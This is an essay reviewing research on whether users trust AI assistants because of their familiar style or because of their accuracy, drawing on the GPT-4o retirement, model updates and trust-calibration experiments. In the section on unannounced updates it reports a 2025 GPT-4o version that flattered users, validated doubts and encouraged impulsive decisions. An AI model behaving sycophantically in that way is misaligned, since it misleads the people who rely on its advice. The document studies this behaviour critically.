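A developer can replace a model with a more accurate one that writes differently, or change what a model gets right while leaving its style much the same. Users normally become familiar with a model's style as they learn how accurate it is, but either change separates the two. If a user's trust is based on familiarity with the style, it should fall after the first kind of change and persist after the second. If it is based on her experience of the model's accuracy, it should come to depend on how accurate the new answers are, once she has had a chance to find out.

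Users need time to judge whether a new model is reliable, because it has no track record. A bookkeeper would sensibly check a new accountant's work more closely than the old one's, even if the new accountant were better. A fall in trust just after a model is replaced could therefore reflect either the loss of a familiar style or reasonable caution about a model with no record.

### OpenAI replaces GPT-4o

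GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and withdrew it from ChatGPT without advance notice (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Many users complained that the new model was cold and robotic. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4o would return for subscribers, and by 12 August paying users could select it again. OpenAI also promised to make GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", according to the technology news site VentureBeat.

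GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4o on standard tests. VentureBeat reports that it solved 74.9% of a set of real-world coding problems, compared with 30.8% for GPT-4o, and that OpenAI had cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6%. But some people who called GPT-5 worse may have been right about the replies they received, because ChatGPT now routed each question automatically to one of several versions of GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users who felt that their questions were going to cheaper, weaker models.

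Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and about 6% did both.

Losing the choice of model was a separate grievance. Posts that mentioned it were nearly twice as likely as other posts to make claims about users' rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%), but not reliably more likely to express grief or attachment. Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private complaints into a collective protest. But this is only an association between kinds of wording, and someone who writes that a change was "forced" on her may be likely to write about rights too. Still, people can resent losing a tool whether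 or not they have grown used to its style.

The posts came from only 381 accounts. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* covers a larger collection of 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 36.7% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 30.6% cited its style or the quality of its replies. The first category combines trust with comfort and the second combines style with quality, so we can't tell from them whether anyone believed GPT-4o's factual claims more readily because they knew its voice.

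Users often complained that the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran 14 scripted emotional conversations with three OpenAI models, five times each, and had an AI judge score the replies. Empathy averaged 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 compared with 8.41) but slightly worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 compared with 9.70).

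Perhaps users missed a familiar manner and called it empathy. But the test could easily have overlooked a real difference in empathy, because the researchers instructed every model to be warm, all the empathy scores were near the top of the scale, and GPT-5-mini was not the model that had replaced GPT-4o in most people's conversations.

### Would people choose GPT-4o without its name?

An anonymous developer built a website where visitors could compare the two models blind. In each of 5, 10 or 20 rounds, visitors picked the better of two answers to the same request. At the end, they learned which model they had chosen more often. According to VentureBeat, a slight majority of the people who posted their results on social media had preferred GPT-5.

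These results can't show which model most visitors preferred, because people chose whether to post them. Suppose 55 of 100 visitors prefer GPT-4o and 45 prefer GPT-5. If 20% of those who prefer GPT-5 post their results, perhaps because the outcome surprised them, and 12% of those who prefer GPT-4o do, then about 58% of the posted results will favour GPT-5. Nobody reported how many visitors had used GPT-4o regularly. The developer had told both models to write short answers without formatting so that visitors couldn't easily tell them apart. That made the vote fairer but removed part of the style that people said they missed.

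Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings to AI developers, ran a more controlled comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5. It paid 490 evaluators to hold 850 personal conversations, such as venting or asking for life advice. Each evaluator saw replies from both models, labeled A and B at random. Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and called the rest a tie.

The margin is small, although Surge AI calls this a clear preference for GPT-4o. If people liked the two models equally, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about one time in eight, even if every conversation were independent. The evaluators' reasons were also mixed. They flagged sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's replies and 2% of GPT-5's, and described more than half of each model's replies as robotic.

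Neither comparison tests for familiarity. Showing regular GPT-4o users the same answers with and without the models' names would measure how the names affect ratings, including through any resentment over losing the model. But regular users may recognise GPT-4o's style without a label, so a test for familiarity would also need blind ratings from similar people who had used a different assistant. No published study appears to have made either of these two comparisons.

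### Most users moved on

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It also said that complaints about the loss of GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that some users still protested, partly because they found the newer model cold.

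The low figure suggests that few people needed GPT-4o's voice enough to keep seeking it out. But it probably understates the model's appeal, because it counts all users when only paying users could select GPT-4o, and because people tend to stay with a product's default. OpenAI had also made the newer models warmer, so users' acceptance of them doesn't show that people got used to a colder voice. GPT-5.1 lasted only a few months. OpenAI removed it on 11 March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

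### When the name stays and the behaviour changes

GPT-4o's regular users were using a model that changed several times. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year. OpenAI finished releasing another on 25 April 2025 without announcing it, because the company expected the change to be subtle. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

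Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares responses to two versions of a product. The results suggested that users liked the update, but some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to the sycophancy. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

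Users noticed the change. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery, including praise for delusional and destructive ideas. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so thousands of complaints could have come from a tiny minority. Someone whose business plan ChatGPT had just praised had less reason to complain than someone who saw such praise in a stranger's screenshot.

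The expert testers sensed a change that OpenAI's measurements had not detected, and knowing the model's voice well may have helped them. Familiarity can warn a user that something is different, but only if the style changes along with the behaviour. If an update had made ChatGPT worse at tax law without changing its tone, the bookkeeper's familiarity with its voice would not have helped her.

### Can users tell when a model has changed?

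An early dispute about GPT-4 shows how hard it is to judge whether a model has become worse. In 2023, many users thought GPT-4 was declining. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on several tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% to 51%, but it improved on questions that required combining several facts, and GPT-3.5 got better at the prime number task. In *Scientific American*'s "Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time", Zou said it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

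AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the study's first version had tested only prime numbers. The June model called nearly every number composite (not prime), so it failed almost every question. When the newsletter tried composite numbers without small factors, the March model wrongly called nearly all of them prime. On this view, GPT-4 had switched from usually guessing "prime" to usually guessing "composite", and its underlying ability had not declined.

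Chen and colleagues later tested GPT-4 on equal numbers of primes and composites, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. The two results may differ because many of the later composites were easy, such as even numbers, and the March model could recognise those. Either way, a user who relied on GPT-4 for this task would have got different answers in June from a model with the same name. The style changed too, as the average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four.

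But users can also think a model is getting worse when it hasn't changed. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing more of GPT-4's flaws once the novelty had worn off. If so, familiarity had lowered their opinion of the model, as it did for some users in the trials that lasted several weeks.

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people notice when the model behind a tool changes without announcement. They had 252 people use a face-recognition tool to identify people in American Civil War photographs. Each person made eight searches, and the tool randomly used an old or a new model for each one. After every search but the first, people said whether the model had changed since the previous one. They were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. They reported a change in 57% of cases where there had been one and in 62% of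 cases where there hadn't.

The old model returned 378 possible matches on average and the new one 20, and the new one ranked correct matches much higher. Participants couldn't identify a switch between the models, but they did rate the new one as more accurate, so their judgements could reflect quality. They had little time to learn how either model behaved, and most searches used a new photograph, which made comparison difficult. A chatbot's regular users might be better at noticing a switch, but they would usually have less evidence to inspect than a page of faces.

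Regular users of programming tools have sometimes noticed changes before the developer could confirm them. In spring 2026, Anthropic reduced how much Claude Code, its programming assistant, reasoned by default. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that users quickly said it felt less intelligent. Anthropic says its own use and tests did not at first reproduce the problems users reported. The complaints were also hard to distinguish from ordinary grumbling, as they had been in August 2025, when bugs degraded some of Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says the company investigated those earlier complaints only after they had grown more frequent and persistent.

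One of the 2026 changes also shows that style and ability are hard to separate in practice. Anthropic added an instruction that made Claude's replies less wordy, and found that, together with other instruction changes, it reduced the quality of Claude's code. The company removed the instruction four days later.

### What earlier experience is worth after an update

An unannounced update makes a user's track record less informative without making the voice any less familiar. Return to the user whose ten successful checks left her 91% sure that her assistant was right 95% of the time rather than 75%. Suppose that each update has a probability c of turning the better assistant into the worse one, and the same probability of doing the reverse. After n updates, the probability that she has the better one is

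Pₙ = ½ + (P₀ − ½) × (1 − 2c)ⁿ,

where P₀ is her confidence before the first update. If c is 10%, her 91% should fall to 83% after one update and 64% after five, the number OpenAI counted in GPT-4o's first year. If she doesn't know about the updates, she will still feel 91% sure.

Real updates probably improve accuracy more often than they reduce it, so an old record may make her too cautious. Her record is also more useful if it covers a whole service through many updates, because it then gives some evidence of how well the developer manages them. But it may not apply to the answer she is reading. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* recounts that in September 2025, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected.

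A visible change at least gives people a reason to start learning again. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the chat logs of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. By the end of their time with GPT-3.5, they had settled into fairly fixed ways of phrasing requests, but with GPT-4 their phrasing varied about as much as a typical new user's. They knew they had changed models, and the logs don't show whether they also checked more of GPT-4's answers.

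## What keeps trust tied to accuracy?

People who have used AI assistants for years, through several changes of model, might be harder to mislead than newcomers. That depends on what they have learned. Someone may understand how language models work, recognise AI prose in general, or know only the voice of one assistant. The bookkeeper knows one assistant's voice very well but may lack the other two kinds of knowledge.

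### Does understanding AI protect people?

Earlier research summarised by Akpinar and colleagues suggests that people with more exposure to AI often trust it more, while people with deeper technical expertise may be more cautious. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports that people with expert knowledge of AI trusted misleading explanations somewhat less than people unfamiliar with it (4.21 against 4.72 on a seven-point scale), though both groups were small and trust did not fall steadily across the groups in between. In a German experiment with 508 adults, by contrast, those who said they knew more about chatbots rated one as slightly more trustworthy, but people who rate their own knowledge highly may just be keen on the technology.

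Caution alone is poor protection against wrong answers. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time and a wary user rejects one answer in ten at random. On average, she will reject 19 correct answers for every wrong one. Understanding AI helps her only if she can use it to judge which answers to doubt.

### Recognising AI prose

Frequent users can become very good at spotting model-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to read articles, half from American publications and half by a model given the same titles. The freelancers said whether a person or a model had written each article and explained why, and nobody told them whether they were right.

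Four participants who never used language models for writing identified 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about half of the human ones as AI. This is close to guessing, yet their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5. The other five participants, who often used models for writing, identified 93% of the AI articles and flagged about 4% of the human ones. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles over five rounds.

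This shows what some frequent users can do, but most may not do as well. After one person did almost perfectly in a first trial, the researchers recruited four more with similar backgrounds. Larger groups have done much worse. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news written by people and by six families of models, and found that participants could not tell the two apart. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026), 214 LinkedIn users judged which posts a model had altered and were right 49% of the time.

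Russell and colleagues' second round suggests that some frequent users had learned to recognize AI prose in general, not just ChatGPT's voice. The AI articles came from GPT-4o in the first round and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the second. Four of the five frequent users had never used Claude, but three of them still caught at least 97% of its articles. The fourth relied heavily on words that AI overuses, and this person's detection rate fell from 97% to 80% while false alarms rose from none to 30%.

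That knowledge can also fail without warning. Another of the five, who relied too much on signs of informality, caught only 17% of the articles by a newer OpenAI model, o1-pro. When the researchers instructed o1-pro to sound human, this person caught none.

None of these people had to find errors. The bookkeeper already knows that a model wrote her answer, and she can't tell whether the deadline is right by spotting words the model often uses.

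### When an AI style lowers trust

Some readers treat a recognisable AI style as a sign of poor work. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) analysed 863 critical reviews of 78 bestselling books on Amazon. Only 4.4% expressed suspicion that AI had written the book, but complaints about shallow content and poor presentation were more common in those reviews than in the rest. Some reviewers seemed to use "AI-generated" as shorthand for formulaic writing. The reviews don't show whether readers disliked a book because it sounded like AI or called it AI because they disliked it.

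Learning that AI contributed to a text can also change how readers see its style. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), 132 responses from readers who had just been told of AI's contribution mentioned a mechanical or unnatural style, and 144 expressed doubts about the author's credibility or expertise. Some of these readers had found the text compelling beforehand, so the disclosure must explain part of their reaction.

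Readers who don't know that AI was involved may react in the opposite way. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), people wrote paragraphs about politics with and without AI. The AI's help made writers seem more confident, better educated and more extreme than their own words did. In a further test, 8,798 readers trusted the writers more when the AI had distorted these impressions more.

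Joos and colleagues found no average difference in trust between original and altered posts. However, when the model got more detailed instructions, readers trusted its posts more and could more easily identify them as AI-altered, so a recognisable style doesn't always reduce trust. The instruction that raised ratings most also told the model to add a new idea. Readers trusted those posts more, although the human author had neither supplied nor checked that idea.

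An AI style therefore seems to lower trust mainly when readers associate it with bad writing or have just learned that an AI wrote the text. This distrust may be no better tied to accuracy than the trust it replaces, since a reader who dismisses every answer that contains a tidy list of reasons will dismiss many correct ones.

### Has trust grown as AI spread?

Exposure to AI may not be enough to build public trust in it. Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?* describes an analysis of more than 230,000 posts on the discussion website Reddit from November 2022 to June 2025. About 31% of posts expressed trust in generative AI, 26% expressed distrust and 41% expressed neither. Trust rose modestly around several product releases in 2023, and distrust rose around OpenAI's developer conference late that year. Trust remained slightly more common than distrust throughout,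 but neither came to dominate as AI spread.

Personal experience was the most common reason for both attitudes, and people mostly discussed whether the technology worked, as one would expect if they were learning from good and bad results. But different people post each month, so the totals might hardly change if existing users grew more trusting while new sceptics joined the discussion. The analysis is better evidence about public opinion than about how one person's attitude changes over eight months.

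Both patterns occurred together in the German experiment. Most participants had negative or undecided attitudes towards chatbots, yet the more often participants used chatbots, the more trustworthy they rated the one in the experiment. As with other surveys of frequent users, this doesn't show whether the use or the trust came first.

### Explanations that adapt to trust

An assistant could instead try to correct a user's trust when it becomes too high or too low. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants chose an answer, saw an AI system's recommendation and stated confidence, and then made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10.

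People who reported high trust were more likely to accept wrong advice on the next problem. Doctors accepted 26% of the system's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The adaptive system added reasons why its recommendation might be right when the trust rating was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when the rating was above 8. The researchers measured inappropriate reliance as the share of wrong advice that people accepted plus the share of correct advice that they refused. The adaptive explanations reduced this total by up to 38% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by up to 20%.

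The 38% figure comes from moments of low trust, when people were refusing good advice. Acceptance of wrong advice fell by 10% to 23% at moments of high trust, which matter more for someone who has grown too comfortable with an assistant. The combined measure also fell, so any extra refusals of correct advice did not cancel the benefit.

Most of these tests used a simulated system whose accuracy the researchers controlled. They also tried the method with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each group. The table covers questions where a person's first answer differed from the model's.

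| Trust before the question | Outcome | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Correct advice refused | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 | Wrong advice accepted | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Below 5 or above 8 | Final answer correct | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The benefit shrank when the simulated system gave reasons against its own advice every time. In one version, where the system overstated its confidence, highly trusting people who saw these reasons every time did worse than those who saw none. People may stop reading an objection that appears under every answer, just as the bookkeeper may no longer notice her assistant's usual mild caution.

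The main practical difficulty is knowing when to intervene. The researchers asked people about their trust after every problem, which would soon annoy someone using an assistant to draft letters. They also tried to estimate trust from the record of each session, but even the best of five methods produced estimates that correlated only 0.51 with the trust people reported.

### Slowing people down

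A simpler remedy is to make people wait before answering. When trust was above 8, Srinivasan and Thomason showed some participants the recommendation but did not let them answer for ten seconds. This reduced over-reliance and improved decisions, even though participants received no new information. A ten-second delay before the recommendation, with a message that the AI was thinking, did not help people who trusted the system too little.

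If the bookkeeper asked 30 questions a day, pausing on each would add up to five minutes. The pauses would help her little unless she used them to think or look something up. Participants in the study could compare the advice with an answer they had already worked out, but she may have no idea how long a customer has to dispute an invoice.

Prompts to decide before seeing the advice are meant to give people such an answer. This study can't show how well they work, because participants decided first in every condition. Over-reliance was still common, with highly trusting people switching to more than half of Llama's wrong answers. Deciding first also takes time on every question and may make people cling to their own view. In the credit-rating experiments, people who made their own estimate first kept giving it extra weight after seeing the system's advice.

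### Stating uncertainty and showing results

Statements of uncertainty can help if they are accurate. In the experiments on explanation length and wording, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's measured confidence. But the doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study saw an accurate confidence figure with every diagnosis and still accepted a quarter of the wrong ones when their trust was high. Accepting some of those diagnoses may have been sensible, since advice that is 90% likely to be right is still sometimes wrong. Expressing doubt may also lead people to reject correct answers.

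Feedback on accuracy gives people a better reason to trust or distrust an assistant. In the experiments where undergraduates argued with a chatbot, its earlier errors reduced their trust only when they learned the correct answers. The main difficulty is that somebody has to find those answers. Feedback would also need to be specific to the task, because an assistant's accuracy on invoices is weak evidence of its accuracy on rashes. The undergraduates answered only reasoning questions, so the results don't show whether people would judge an assistant's accuracy separately for each kind of task.

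People's impressions of a system's accuracy are a poor substitute for counting its errors. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had people review the output of a system that was right 80% of the time in each of three rounds. In one experiment, 107 people checked whether the system had found the faces in photographs, and they thought it was less accurate in the third round than in the first. In two others, with 144 and 94 people, the system sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and participants thought it was becoming more accurate.

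Nearly all of them could recognise the system's errors, so their mistake was in judging how often the errors occurred. The textbook results look like an effect of familiarity, and they appeared even among people who had no reason to think the system was learning. But the photographs produced the opposite trend. The researchers suggest that people remembered the obvious mistakes in photographs, while readers of the textbook passages gradually came to accept the system's reasoning. With a running tally of errors, both groups could have seen that the error rate had not changed.

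### Disclaimers

Disclaimers take almost no time to read, but the evidence that they work is weak. The German researchers showed their 508 participants a conversation in which a chatbot gave advice about sunscreen. Half also saw a warning that the source of the chatbot's data was unknown and the quality might be poor. The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy the chatbot seemed or how credible people found its advice. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

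More than half of the participants failed a question checking what they had read about the chatbot's sources. Excluding these participants didn't change the result, so inattention is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The advice was also correct, so the experiment could not show whether a disclaimer helps people reject wrong answers.

Making people acknowledge a warning may not help either. Röttger and colleagues showed pop-ups to some of 669 writers before they edited an AI version of their opinion, and again before they chose between that version and their own. Some pop-ups warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Writers who saw pop-ups did not edit the AI version more often or choose it less often than writers who saw none.

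### Could changing the voice help?

Pauses, objections and prompts to decide before seeing an assistant's answer are meant to change how people rely on it by making them think harder about what it tells them. Neither these measures nor feedback on the assistant's accuracy makes its voice less familiar, but feedback gives people better evidence for judging whether to trust it.

To reduce the effect of familiarity itself, a developer would have to change the style or help users discount it. For example, an assistant might give legal deadlines in a plain format reserved for them. None of the experiments on pauses, explanations or disclaimers tested such a change. Users would presumably get used to the new format in time, and if the assistant kept changing its voice, they would lose one clue that the underlying model had changed. The two-phase experiment would show whether the idea is worth pursuing,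 since a less familiar voice would have nothing to correct if the familiarity effect F were close to zero.

It might also help to tell users that a familiar voice can seem more believable. The fluency account predicts that people will discount a feeling of ease once they know its source. The pop-ups failed, which is discouraging, but those writers were judging versions of their own opinions and had no wrong answers to catch.

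### Changing how raters work

Developers can also change how they collect ratings. Blind comparison hides the models' names but not their styles. In a study by Russell and colleagues, frequent AI users recognised unlabelled AI prose, although the researchers did not ask them which assistant had written it.

A developer could go further and have one model rewrite both answers in the same style before raters see them. But when Röttger and colleagues gave a model a person's full paragraph and asked it only to rewrite it, readers' impressions of the writer shifted by an average of 4.8 points on 100-point scales. Rewriting answers might similarly change the content that raters are supposed to judge.

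Scoring correctness and style separately would at least show when raters like one and doubt the other. In a pilot study for *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), 20 researchers compared passages from scientific papers with a model's rewritten versions, without being told which were which. On a scale from −2 to 2, they preferred the rewritten versions by 0.44 points for clarity but by only 0.08 for trustworthiness, which could be due to chance. These readers could evidently find a text clearer without trusting it much more. But no group gave a single overall score for comparison, so the study can't show that separate scoring helped readers make this distinction. Nobody checked whether the passages were accurate, either.

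Scoring correctness separately also can't stop style from influencing that score. The crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers even though they were specifically marking errors. Style control adjusts for layout after the votes are in, so it can't recover errors that voters never noticed.

Expert checking deals with accuracy more directly. According to earlier research cited in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), fluent AI text sways experts less than it sways people with less experience. But the doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study were experts too, and they still accepted more wrong diagnoses when their trust was high. An expert who looks up each claim should be safer than one who judges whether the answer sounds right, but looking things up is slow and expensive.

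A developer could therefore have experts check a sample of the answer pairs that raters compared. Suppose the experts find 200 pairs in which the answers are equally correct, and raters chose the answer in the more familiar style in 114 of them, or 57%. If style made no difference, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance only about one time in 20. The developer would still have to rule out other reasons for the preference, such as greater clarity.

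Having people rate an assistant repeatedly over several weeks could show which styles they tire of or come to favour. The month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots suggests this matters, because most of the warm versions' early advantage disappeared. But ratings can change even when the assistant hasn't improved. Participants in Honeycutt and colleagues' study changed their estimates of the system's accuracy within half an hour, although its actual accuracy stayed the same.

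A developer would need new answers of known accuracy each week to interpret such changes, because repeating the old ones could make them seem truer. It would also need a fresh group of raters to compare with the regular ones. If the regular raters approved more wrong answers in the assistant's style than the new raters did, and the two groups were otherwise alike, exposure to the style would be a likely cause. The results would take weeks to arrive, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

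Correcting a style can also make a product less popular. Röttger and colleagues used reward models to choose AI text that distorted writers' views less. This reduced the distortions that writers had objected to, but they were then less willing to accept the text.
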